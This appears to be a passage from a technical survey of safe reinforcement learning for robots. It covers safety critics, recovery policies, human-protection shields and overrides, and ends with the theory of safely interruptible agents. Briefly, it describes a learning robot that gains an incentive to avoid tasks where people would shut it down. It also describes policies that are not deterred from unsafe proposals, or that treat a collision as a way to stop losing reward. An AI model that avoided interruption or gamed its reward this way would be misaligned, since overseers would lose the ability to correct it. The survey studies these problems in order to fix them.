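A barrier function or a predictive filter needs a model of how the robot moves. Engineers have a good model for a cart on flat tiles, but at best a rough one for a walking robot whose feet slip or an arm that pushes loose objects. In those cases, they can instead train a neural network called a *safety critic* from experience to estimate how likely a proposed action is to end in failure. A *recovery policy* takes over when the estimate is above a threshold.

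### Learning the chance of failure

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, in *Recovery RL*, train a critic $Q$ to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = C(s) + (1 - C(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $C(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the robot takes there, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor for danger. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, then $Q$ is the probability that the robot will ever fail. With a smaller value, distant failures count for less, so the discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the override reacts. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, it reacts to a certain failure at most 11 decisions ahead, or 1.1 seconds for the parcel robot. With 0.99, it reacts almost 12 seconds ahead.

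The training data are recorded steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and whether the robot failed. Suppose the data contain one fall from the platform and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9. The failure state gets a risk value of 1, the action just before it gets 0.9, the action before that gets 0.81, and so on. Repeated passes through the data spread these values backwards from the edge.

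The risk estimate for an action also depends on what the robot does after it. Suppose the parcel robot is half a metre from the edge, moving at 1 m/s, and the policy proposes driving on for one more decision. If the robot then keeps driving, it reaches the edge after five decisions, and the risk is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If it brakes instead, it needs 0.15 m to stop and has 0.4 m left, so the risk is zero. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy.

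The recovery policy learns to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk. One version is a second neural network, and another plans a few steps ahead using a model of the robot's motion learned from data.

### Failures to learn from

A critic can learn which actions are dangerous only if its training data include failures, preferably ones that cause little damage. Without them, the failure signal $C$ is always 0, and a critic that outputs zero for every action fits the data perfectly.

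Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person stage failures, for example by gently tipping over a glass so that the robot doesn't have to knock one off a table. In a simulated task in which an arm had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they pretrained the critic and recovery policy on 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 turned out to be enough. Performance dropped sharply without pretraining. It dropped much less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task, so most of the useful knowledge about danger came from the earlier data.

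The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five other safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, including mazes with walls to avoid and the block-lifting task. The score was the number of successes divided by safety violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 80 times higher than the next best method. On a real surgical research arm, which had to reach a target without entering a stay-out zone, it scored 12 times higher.

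This score is a poor measure of how often a robot fails. A robot with 99 successes and 1 violation scores 50, and so does a robot with 999 successes and 19 violations. For a robot beside a drop, the second record is far worse. The physical test also only required the arm to keep its tip out of a zone, and involved no drop or fall.

Another way to get examples of failure is to let the robot fail during training and learn from each failure. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train a *reset policy* to return the robot to its starting state. Its critic estimates how well a return would go, so here a low value means danger. If the value of a proposed action is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the robot carries out the action. This test is stricter than avoiding failure, since a robot may be safe somewhere it can't easily return from. Thananjeyan and colleagues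 call full resets impractical or inefficient in some tasks, and their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state.

*Leave no Trace* included two tests on simulated cliffs. A "cheetah" learned to run on a 14 m cliff, and a two-legged walker learned to walk on a 6 m one. On the cheetah task, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training, and the final policy earned substantially more reward.

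The drop in manual resets does not show that falls also dropped to a tenth, because the two methods use different rules for resets. Ordinary training resets the robot after every episode, whether or not it has fallen. The new method calls for a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row, so a cheetah at the bottom of the cliff can go through several attempts before its fall is counted. Tests that changed only the takeover threshold give better evidence. With a less cautious threshold, the cheetah and an arm pushing a puck needed more manual resets, which suggests that the early takeovers prevented some irreversible mistakes.

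Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot must encounter a danger before it can learn to avoid it. Learning to avoid a real cliff would mean losing at least one robot.

### Falls on a real quadruped

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google trained a real four-legged robot, the 12.7 kg Unitree A1, with two policies and counted its falls. One policy learned the task, and the other, a recovery controller, took over when the robot was close to falling. They detected this with hand-written limits rather than a learned critic. The limits included a tilt of 15 degrees, a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s and a range of body heights, and the researchers adjusted them on the real robot while it moved at random.

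The robot practised three skills:

| Skill | Practice time (minutes) | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery controller, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 45 | 0 | 20% to nearly 0% |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 | 0 | fell during training |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 | 4 | 82.5% to 67.5% |

Yang (2022) reports the four falls in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Google's blog post about the work. Four falls is one every seven minutes in the hardest task, even though the robot had already practised that task in simulation.

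The last column helps show whether the policy learned to be safe by itself. In the energy-saving walk, the policy was penalized for triggering the recovery controller and almost stopped doing so. In the balancing task, the recovery controller was still in control for two thirds of the steps at the end, so the count of four falls mostly reflects that controller's performance.

These results also depended on a good deal of conventional engineering. The learned policy set parameters such as step frequency and foot position, and a model-based controller converted these into motor commands. For recovery on the real robot, a model-based controller tuned in simulation worked better than a learned policy.

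All of these were falls from standing on a floor. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to teaching a real robot about an edge. A small quadruped called Minitaur had to stay inside a 5 m by 2 m practice area. Before each attempt, a scheduler chose the walking direction that pointed towards the centre of the area. If the robot still got close to the boundary and was heading out, the attempt ended early. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in an hour and a half. Two of three training runs needed no human help, and in the third a person had to free the robot from a corner twice. An earlier project without the scheduler had needed hundreds of interventions.

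A similar scheduler could keep a practising robot away from a platform edge, though the policy would learn nothing about the edge from it. When an episode stopped early, Ha and colleagues calculated the return as if the robot could have walked on, rather than treating the stop as a failure, so the policies had no incentive to turn back before the boundary.

### Running robots and humanoids

Most legged robots have too many variables to compute reachability on a grid, so newer methods estimate similar safety values from simulated experience. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a quadruped that runs at up to 3.1 m/s. They first trained a running policy that avoids obstacles, then trained a network on 200,000 simulated runs of that policy to predict whether it would reach its goal without a collision. When the network predicts failure, the system searches for a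 speed and turning rate that the network rates as safe, and a recovery policy follows that command.

The simulation test had eight obstacles in a 5.5 m by 4 m space, which was much more crowded than most of the training.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
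| With the learned override | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
| Lagrangian training, no override | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |

The override removed about three quarters of the collisions, but in most of the runs where it prevented one, the robot failed to arrive in time. That is better than hitting something at running speed. One run in eighteen still ended in a collision. On the real robot, 9 or 10 of every 10 runs succeeded at each of three sites, which is encouraging, but there were too few runs to establish a low collision rate.

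*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a humanoid with 29 joints. Its critic estimates how far any part of the robot will intrude into a protected region, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible from then on. A second network, the filter, changes the proposed action as little as it can while keeping the estimate within the limit. If no action is safe, the filter looks for the one with the smallest predicted intrusion, so the robot does not need a separate recovery policy.

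With the filter, the robot stayed out of the region in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated walking runs, compared with 80.37% without it, and kept 97% of the reward. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, the figure fell to 85.45%, meaning some part of the robot entered the region in almost 600 runs.

A much simpler override did nearly as well as FAITH. It treated the humanoid as a point that can move in any direction, used a barrier function, and in its strictest setting scored 99.95% on the walking task and 84.52% on the pushing task. The gap between the two methods on the pushing task is small enough to be due to chance. FAITH's clearer advantage was in walking, where it earned about 8% more reward than the best barrier setting with the same safety rate.

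The safety rates do not count falls. The humanoid learned to give up its balance after a hard push and fall away from the protected region. The researchers also demonstrated this behavior on a real robot, with boxes marking the region, but reported no failure rates for those trials.

### Errors where data are scarce

A learned critic's main weakness is that it has the least data where its errors are most dangerous. Suppose the parcel robot records 10,000 decisions, during which it falls 20 times at 1 m/s. Each fall contributes at most three fatal decisions: the one that left too little room to brake, and up to two more before the edge. At most 60 decisions are therefore fatal, and a critic that gave every action zero risk would have an average squared error of at most 0.006 on these data. That error would look excellent on a training curve, but the override would never step in.

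The shortage gets worse as the override improves, because a robot that always turns back early collects no experience of what happens closer to the edge. Zhang and colleagues keep old unsafe steps in the training data and let a backup policy, which takes the action with the lowest estimated harm, control some training runs. They compared training with and without these runs on a simulated object that has to brake before a boundary, much like the parcel robot. The object trained with the runs stayed safe in every test that started from a state where safety was possible. The safety rate without them averaged 84% and varied widely between training attempts.

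The way engineers label failures also affects how well a network recognises danger. He et al. first used a label that jumped from −1 to 1 at the moment of collision, and the network failed to recognise danger at the sides of obstacles. They then relabelled the last ten steps before each collision so that the danger rose gradually. In simulation, this cut the collision rate from 14.7% to 5.7%.

A critic can also be wrong because it learned from the wrong behaviour. Yang and colleagues compared their hand-written limits with their version of Recovery RL, whose critic was pretrained on a policy that tried to fall. In the simulated task of walking with feet close together, the critic triggered recovery about four times as often as the limits did, yet the robot fell 603 times with the critic and 335 times with the limits. In the first round of training on the real robot, recovery took up 75.6%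 of the steps under the critic and 6.8% under the limits, with no falls in either case. A critic can trigger recovery too often if it has only seen robots drive on, because it will treat a recoverable position, such as the parcel robot's half a metre from the edge, as dangerous. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that choice of training data than against critics in general.

Training several critics helps in unfamiliar states, where their estimates tend to disagree. Eysenbach and colleagues normally used 20. With a single critic, the puck-pushing robot failed to learn its task and still needed many manual resets.

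### Wider margins, longer lookahead and proofs

The simplest response to an unreliable critic is to set a more cautious threshold. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues cut manual resets by 78% this way without slowing learning. But when He and colleagues tried four thresholds on their running robot, the collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8%. A stricter threshold catches states that the critic rates as slightly too risky, but it still misses fatal states that the critic rates as clearly safe.

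Hand-written limits have a similar problem. When Yang and colleagues halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate in simulation, the number of falls decreased from 335 to 275, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The reward decreased by more than half.

Looking ahead worked better. Once the recovery controller is in charge, the system can use an approximate model to predict whether the robot would soon be in trouble again if the learned policy took over. It hands back control only if the prediction is clear. Yang and colleagues varied the length of this check in simulation:

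| Lookahead (s) | Falls | Steps under recovery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.08 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 0.16 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

The longest check prevented 63% of the falls with little loss of reward, but there were still 204 falls in 13,600 attempts, or about one in 67. The real robot's computer was too slow to run the check, so the robot instead stayed under the recovery controller for one second each time.

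A more ambitious approach is to train the filter and then prove that it is safe. This is hard to do with a neural network, so in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) build the filter as a quadratic program with linear conditions on the action, as engineers often do with barrier functions. Reinforcement learning sets the numbers in those conditions, so training needs no explicit model. They then solve an optimisation problem to check, across every state in the safe set and every possible proposed action, whether the filtered action could take the robot outside the set. If there is no such case, the robot can never leave the set.

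The proof still needs a model, though, because the search uses the equations of motion to work out where each action leads. Yin and colleagues assume that these equations are linear and known. They also assume that the filter solves its optimisation problem completely, although the fast version they recommend stops after about ten rounds of calculation. A slow cart near a straight edge may fit these assumptions, but engineers can already protect such a cart with a braking calculation. A walking robot doesn't fit them well, since its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot lands or slips.

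### What changes at a real drop

None of these experiments tested a learning robot near a real drop. The cliffs were simulated, and the real quadrupeds fell only to the floor they stood on. Some of the methods would need substantial changes before anyone tested them on a raised platform.

Neither critic could detect a drop from its current inputs. The robot used by He and colleagues describes its surroundings by 11 horizontal distances to obstacles. A horizontal ray would hit nothing beyond a platform edge, so the drop would look like open floor. Zhang and colleagues remove the ground from their laser scans before the data reach the filter, so missing ground would not change the filter's input. Both critics would need new inputs, such as images from a downward-facing depth camera, and new training that included drops.

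Tuning would also be harder. Yang and colleagues adjusted their limits by letting the real robot move at random and checking whether it fell, which would be reckless beside a railway track. Their recovery movements also rely on floor in every direction. In the balancing task, the robot catches itself by putting its lifted legs down and outwards. At the edge of a platform, one of those legs could come down over the track.

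## How are people protected while a robot learns beside them?

A safety critic needs examples of failure, but researchers can't collect real collisions with people. Those who want a guarantee of safety near people instead calculate everywhere a person could be during the next fraction of a second and keep the moving robot out of that space.

### One control cycle

Thumm and Althoff's 2022 shield does this for a simulated arm with six joints, mounted on a worktable where a person is also working. The policy acts every 200 ms. It receives the arm's joint positions and speeds, the goal, and the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the arm's tip. It outputs a target angle for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from the current one. While the arm moves towards that target, the shield repeats four steps every 4 ms:

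1. It takes the next 4 ms of the intended motion and appends a full braking manoeuvre. The braking follows the path the arm was already on, so the arm doesn't swing into new space as it stops.
2. It computes all the space the arm could occupy until it has stopped. Each link gets a *capsule*, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end, large enough to contain the link's whole movement.
3. It computes all the space the person could occupy in the same time, also as capsules. It starts from the measured body position, adds the measurement error, and assumes that every joint of the body can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.
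4. If no arm capsule meets a human capsule, the arm carries out the 4 ms of intended motion. Otherwise it runs the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

Capsules make the check fast because a computer needs only a few operations to test whether two of them overlap. They overlap only when the shortest distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii. On a laptop, one complete verification took 0.5 ms on average, an eighth of the time available.

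The arm's joints can also change speed by up to 10 rad/s per second in an emergency stop, compared with 2 rad/s per second in ordinary motion. A joint at its top speed of 2 rad/s therefore stops in about 0.23 s, rather than the 1.1 s it would take under the ordinary limits. A hand can move 0.46 m in that time, so the capsule around a person's forearm has to grow by that much in every direction.

This is a predictive filter with braking as its fallback, so its guarantee holds from the first random action of an untrained policy.

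### Why frequent checks allow more movement

If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to verify in advance that the arm could move for the full 200 ms and then brake for 0.23 s without touching the person. A hand can move 0.85 m in that time. With a check every 4 ms, the hand can move only 0.46 m before the arm stops. If a hand were 0.6 m from the arm's path, the shield would therefore block the whole action if it checked once per action, but the arm could start moving if it checked every 4 ms.

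The fast check also only needs to establish that the arm can still stop in time, not that the whole action is safe. The arm can therefore start moving towards a spot where somebody is standing, continuing if the person steps away and braking otherwise. Once the path clears, a stopped arm can start again within milliseconds, without waiting for the policy's next decision.

Running the shield more often brings little benefit beyond a certain rate. In *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms that work with people, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) ran the shield 25 times per decision and found that 50 times gave similar results. For a 200 ms action, this means running it every 8 ms instead of every 4 ms, and a hand moves less than a centimetre in that time.

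The gain would be larger for the parcel robot. If the robot spends its whole 0.1 s reaction time waiting for the policy, a shield that checks every 4 ms would cut the buffer around a walking person from 1.09 m to about 0.84 m at 1 m/s.

### What happened in training

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without it, each for 6,000 episodes of at most 100 decisions, or 20 seconds. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions while the person walked up to the table and used a wrench. In the other, the person blocked the shortest path, so the arm had to go around or wait.

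| Task | Policy | Episodes with a collision while the arm moved | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | No shield | about 20% | about 65% |
| Random goals | Shield | none | about 65% |
| Person in the way | No shield | nearly all at first, about 25% later | did not learn to |
| Person in the way | Shield | none | learned to go round |

On random goals, the policy without a shield learned slightly faster, but both policies performed equally well by the end. Most of the shielded arm's failures were timeouts, usually because the person was blocking the goal. On the harder task, the shield helped the policy learn. This is probably because a collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm rarely gained experience on the other side of the person.

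The reward may also have put the unshielded policy at a disadvantage. The policy received −1 for every decision until the arm reached the goal, so a collision could stop it from losing more reward, much as a fall does for a parcel robot when the penalty for falling is too small. Thumm and Althoff tried adding a large negative reward for collisions and letting the unshielded policy act 50 or 250 times a second. They report that neither change helped, but they don't give the numbers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the shield works, but weaker evidence that a carefully tuned penalty would have failed.

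### A stopped robot can still be touched

The shield guarantees only passive motion safety, which means that the arm stops completely before any contact with a person. In the experiment with random goals, about 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the simulated person walked into the motionless arm.

That rate is weak evidence about real workers, since the simulated person was a recording and couldn't see the arm. But people do back into things while talking, and a stationary arm may be holding a sharp tool.

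The proof also holds only if the person is measured within a known error and the arm follows its planned path exactly. If a hand moved at 2.5 m/s instead of the assumed 2 m/s, it could be 11 cm beyond the calculated space by the time the arm stopped.

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) counts every collision as a failure, including one with a stationary robot, but assumes that a person who cannot otherwise be sure of avoiding a crash will brake at a set rate or harder. The person may also steer within limits while braking. Before each action, the shield computes every position that the person and the robot could reach if the robot took the action and both then braked. It allows the action only if they always come to rest without touching.

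The researchers tested the shield in simulated driving, on merging lanes, a crossing and a left turn across traffic. The shielded controller was hand-written, ignored people and drove straight for its goal, so nothing in the experiment was learning. The shielded robot had no unsafe runs with simulated people, who followed a standard model of pedestrian movement. The researchers then asked 18 people to steer the human's vehicle with a keyboard, putting safety first but trying to beat the robot to the goal.

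With these users, the shielded robot had unsafe runs. An ordinary planner without a shield that assumed people would keep their current speed was somewhat safer, though slower. Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible without endangering the simulated people, and they expect more cautious settings based on real drivers to solve the problem. They may be right, but settings that never failed with simulated people failed with the first 18 real ones, and any shield that relies on a model of human caution carries the same risk.

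The fallback in this method can be a delayed stop instead of an immediate one. In one version, the robot drives through a junction marked as a no-stop zone and brakes on the far side. It took slightly longer to reach its goal but never stopped in the junction. The parcel robot could use the same rule to avoid blocking a train door.

### Shields that allow gentle contact

Handovers require contact, so in these tasks *Human-Robot Gym* lets the arm keep moving, but the shield slows it to 5 mm/s before any possible contact.

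*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a faster version called SARA shield. It limits the arm's kinetic energy according to which body part the arm might touch and whether the arm could clamp it.

The shield uses the same capsules to check whether clamping is possible. It rules out clamping if the body part cannot reach the table during the motion, if the gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the body part, or if every point of the arm's link is moving away from the table. Similar checks cover clamping between two links of the arm. The next table gives some of the energy limits. The speeds in brackets are for an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the value in one of the experiments.

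| Body part | Blunt surface | Sharp edge, clamped | Sharp edge, free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
| Chest | 1.6 J (0.87 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.31 m/s) |
| Face | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) |

If the shield treated every contact as clamping, an arm with a sharp-edged tool could approach a hand at only 0.10 m/s. When the shield can rule out clamping, it allows four times that speed.

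To measure the benefit, the researchers recorded six people doing five jobs at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth on a fixed path among these people, under several safety rules, and measured how much of the path it completed compared with an arm under no rule.

| Safety rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
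| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Allow contact, treat all of it as clamping | 82.3% |
| Allow contact, check whether clamping is possible | 92.6% |

The figures are for a blunt tool. In a live test, a real arm completed 55.9% of the path under the third rule, the one from 2022, and 93.7% under SARA shield. The researchers also drove the arm against a certified force gauge, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit.

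The arm followed a script throughout, so these results show how much freedom the shield leaves but not what a policy would learn under it. The guarantee is also narrower than that of the stopping shield. It assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact, because the energy limit counts only the arm's movement. It also assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, while the 2022 shield allows for 2 m/s. Finally, it covers only the initial impact. If the arm keeps pressing on the person, a separate reaction, which took up to 100 ms in the tests, has to release them.

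### Learning to touch gently

An override can make contact safe without the policy learning anything about force. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the policy itself to use less force. Their arm picks small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm. It gets 500 points for reaching the object, plus twice the difference between 50 N and the force on the hand. A touch of 10 N adds 80 points, and a blow of 100 N subtracts 100. The arm still gains 400 points overall from the blow, so this reward encourages a softer touch but doesn't make the policy avoid hard contact in every case.

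In simulation, a policy that learned only to reach the hand exceeded 50 N of force in 52% of runs. With a reward for low force, the figure fell to 13%. After the researchers adjusted the weights and added terms for smooth movement and for smaller steps near the hand, it fell to one or two runs in 1,000 (the paper gives both figures). The final policy completed about 87% of its tasks, compared with 56% for a Lagrangian method and 33% for CPO.

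On the real arm, an added override slowed any command that would give the robot's hand more than 0.30 J of energy, equivalent to 0.80 m/s. Twelve people then took part in 360 handovers, and the measured force stayed below 10 N.

Under the spring model of contact, the energy cap does not guarantee that the force stays under 50 N, although Mulkana and colleagues present it as doing so. With a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the round figure from the earlier speed calculation, 0.30 J produces about 120 N against a hand that can't give way. Even a half-kilogram hand free to recoil would feel about 70 N. The gentle approach that the policy had learned therefore probably did more than the override to keep forces low in the handovers.

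### Restricting the policy to allowed motions

The *constraint manifold* method changes how the policy's commands translate into motion, so that near a limit, every command keeps the robot within it. Puze Liu's group first tried the method on air hockey, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to people who move.

A case with one dimension shows the idea. Let $d$ be the distance between the robot's hand and a person, and $\delta$ the smallest distance allowed. The method introduces an extra variable $\mu$ and requires

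$$\delta - d + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0$$

so that $d = \delta + \frac{1}{2}\mu^2$, which can never be less than $\delta$. The policy now controls movement along this curve. The distance changes at the rate $\dot d = \mu\dot\mu$, and at the limit, where $\mu = 0$, that rate is zero whatever the policy does. If $\delta$ is 0.1 m, then $\mu$ is 1 at a distance of 0.6 m and 0.5 at 0.225 m. The same change in $\mu$ therefore moves the hand only half as fast at the shorter distance. The robot slows down as it gets closer, as it would under a barrier function.

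In this simple version, $\mu$ could be 1 or −1 at 0.6 m, and the same command would move the hand in opposite directions in the two cases. The policy doesn't receive $\mu$ as an input, so training can fail. Liu and colleagues replaced the squared term with a formula that gives one value of $\mu$ for each distance and leaves commands almost unchanged far from the limit. They also added a correction for the person's measured velocity, which moves the robot back when somebody approaches. A neural network estimates the distance from points on the robot to the person's body.

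In one study, a simulated two-armed robot practised delivering a cup of water to a table while a recorded person moved about. It averaged 9.2 collisions over 2 million training steps, though the number varied widely between runs. At 30 decisions a second, the rate in the same group's other arm tasks, that would be one collision every two hours.

In 25 trials with the real robot, a person looked at a phone and reached for an object while the robot delivered its cup, filled with sugar in case of spills. The robot succeeded in 24 trials and never touched the person, but with so few trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11%. The robot came within 0.185 m of the person on average, a distance that a hand moving at 2 m/s covers in less than a tenth of a second. The stopping shield would not let a fast-moving arm come that close, because it accounts for any movement the person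 could make, while the constraint method responds to the movement the person is making now.

### Recorded, simulated and live people

All of the learned policies here trained in simulation, and people took part only after training ended.

| Robot | People during training | People during tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that stops before contact | one recording, shifted in place and time | the same recording |
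| Arm allowed to touch people | none, scripted path | recordings of six people, then a live test |
| Arm that picks objects from a palm | a flat plate standing in for a hand | 12 participants, 360 handovers |
| Two-armed robot with a cup | one set of recorded movements | live person told to ignore the robot, 25 trials |
| Vehicle in simulated traffic | none, hand-written controller | simulated people, then 18 keyboard users |

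In principle, the stopping shield could protect a person during real training, but someone would have to work at the table for up to 33 hours while the robot made the 600,000 decisions allowed for in Thumm and Althoff's training, at 200 ms each. Liu and colleagues call training a real robot from scratch impractical because it would take so long, someone would have to reset the scene after every episode, and the random exploration could strain the motors.

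Recordings of human movement usually substitute for real people, and *Human-Robot Gym* provides the widest range of them among the papers covered here. It has eight tasks, from simple reaching to handovers and joint hammering, each with 8 to 15 recorded movements. Because a recording's timing is fixed, when the simulated person has to wait for a part, the program plays a short stretch forwards and backwards at varying speeds, so that the person fidgets instead of freezing.

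Thumm and colleagues tested whether policies merely memorise the recordings they are trained on. They trained on seven recordings of a person lifting an object with the robot, tested on two others, and repeated this with different splits. Success was only slightly lower on the unseen movements. This suggests the policies can handle small variations in one job, but all nine recordings showed people cooperating with the robot, and none showed someone who had lost patience or stopped paying attention.

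Policies mastered reaching and succeeded close to 100% of the time at picking and placing, but none of the methods solved the tasks that depended most on the person, which were taking an object from them and stacking blocks with them. In their 2023 study on reducing interventions, Thumm and colleagues report that a policy trained in this environment has since worked in real settings with people.

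The main limitation of a recording is that the people in it can't react to the robot. Liu and colleagues note that a real person would probably try to avoid the robot, which would make their test harder than real life in that respect. But people's reactions can also make things worse, for instance when they step aside in the same direction as the robot. Gu and colleagues note that most safe-learning methods don't account for how people and robots influence each other, and that policies trained against copies of themselves tend to do badly with human partners.

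These papers all describe research with prototypes and simulations. None of them documents a commercial product that continues reinforcement learning near people while a controller can override its actions.

### Mobile robots and humanoids

The evidence for robots that move around is thinner. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross a room, but the moving obstacle was another robot that ignored it. The constraint method led to far fewer collisions than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also did better than a safety layer that corrected actions only when they would break a constraint, which suggests that slowing down early matters more when the obstacle moves. On this task, however, a hand-written rule under the same constraints did better than the learned policy.

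*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* lists arms on mobile bases and humanoids as future work. A slow wheeled robot should be easier to handle than a humanoid, because it can brake to a standstill as an arm does. Braking along the planned path would also suit the parcel robot, which must not swerve over the platform edge to avoid a passenger. Perception would be harder, because the live tests with the cup and with SARA shield used motion capture to track a person's whole body, and a railway platform has no such system.

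The fourth step of the control cycle is the problem for a humanoid, because the fail-passive gap leaves the shield without a verified stop that it can start at any moment. The shield would have to verify a short sequence of steps that ends in a balanced stand, and keep people out of the space where the robot might fall. The humanoid with the FAITH filter fell away from a protected region, which would be the wrong response if somebody were standing on the side it fell toward.

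## What does the learning algorithm learn from a step that was overridden?

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the policy learns from this record. If an override has replaced the policy's action, engineers have to choose whether to store the proposed action or the executed one, and the policy learns different things from each.

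### Three ways to record one step

Suppose the parcel robot is 0.22 m from the edge, moving at 1 m/s, and the policy proposes to keep driving. The predictive filter brakes instead, so the robot will stop 0.07 m from the edge. The reward function deducts the usual 0.01 points for the decision.

| What engineers record | Action stored | Reward stored | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | brake | −0.01 | braking here is safe |
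| Proposed action | drive on | −0.01 | driving on here is as good as braking |
| Proposed action with an intervention penalty of 1 | drive on | −1.01 | driving on here is 1 point worse than braking |

Recording the executed action gives the algorithm accurate data, because braking did produce the recorded result. But "drive on" at 0.22 m never appears in the data, so the algorithm can't learn its value from experience. In a table of values, that entry keeps the number the programmer started with. A neural network extrapolates from similar cases, probably those at 0.32 m, where the filter let the robot drive on and nothing went wrong. The network is therefore likely to overestimate the value of driving on at 0.22 m, where it would lead to a fall.

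If the learning algorithm records the proposed action, the record is accurate for the robot with its override but not for the platform alone. At an edge, the robot brakes whether the policy proposes driving on or braking, so both proposals lead to the same reward and next state and get the same value. The policy therefore has no reason to avoid proposing to drive over the edge.

With the penalty, the policy has a reason to brake, but it learns the penalty for an intervention rather than the consequences of a fall. It loses the same 1 point whether the rejected action would have taken the robot slightly too close to the edge or onto the rails.

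Even a policy that learns from its proposed actions may not learn which of two bad proposals is worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem *action aliasing*. Suppose the override uses projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and limits the parcel robot to 0.5 m/s towards the edge. Whether the policy proposes 0.6, 0.8 or 1 m/s, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and receives the same reward, so nothing in the records shows that 0.6 was nearly right.

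The paper compares treating the override as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. In the first design, the policy's action is the proposed one, and the override affects only what follows. The second design usually makes the projection the last layer of the neural network, so training can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Aliasing remains in this design too. Lowering the proposal from 0.8 to 0.7 m/s still gives 0.5 m/s, so the calculated effect is zero and provides no signal for lowering the proposal. The override leaves the speed along the edge unchanged, so training can still improve that part of the action.

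A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores the missing difference. The three proposals would then lose 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points, and the policy could gradually learn to slow down.

### Learning as if nobody had stepped in

Theoretical work on this problem goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Orseau and Armstrong asked how a person could interrupt a learning robot without changing what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns nothing. An outdoor job therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, so the robot has an incentive to stay inside even though its designers valued the outdoor job more highly.

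Orseau and Armstrong call a robot *safely interruptible* if its policy, despite interruptions during training, approaches the best policy for a world without them. To get there, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy and not as an event in the world:

$$\pi_{\text{run}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

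An interruption replaces the learned policy $\pi$ with a fallback $\pi_{\text{int}}$, such as stepping back from a cliff. State $s$ calls for an interruption with probability $I(s)$, and the interruption then takes effect with probability $\theta$. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

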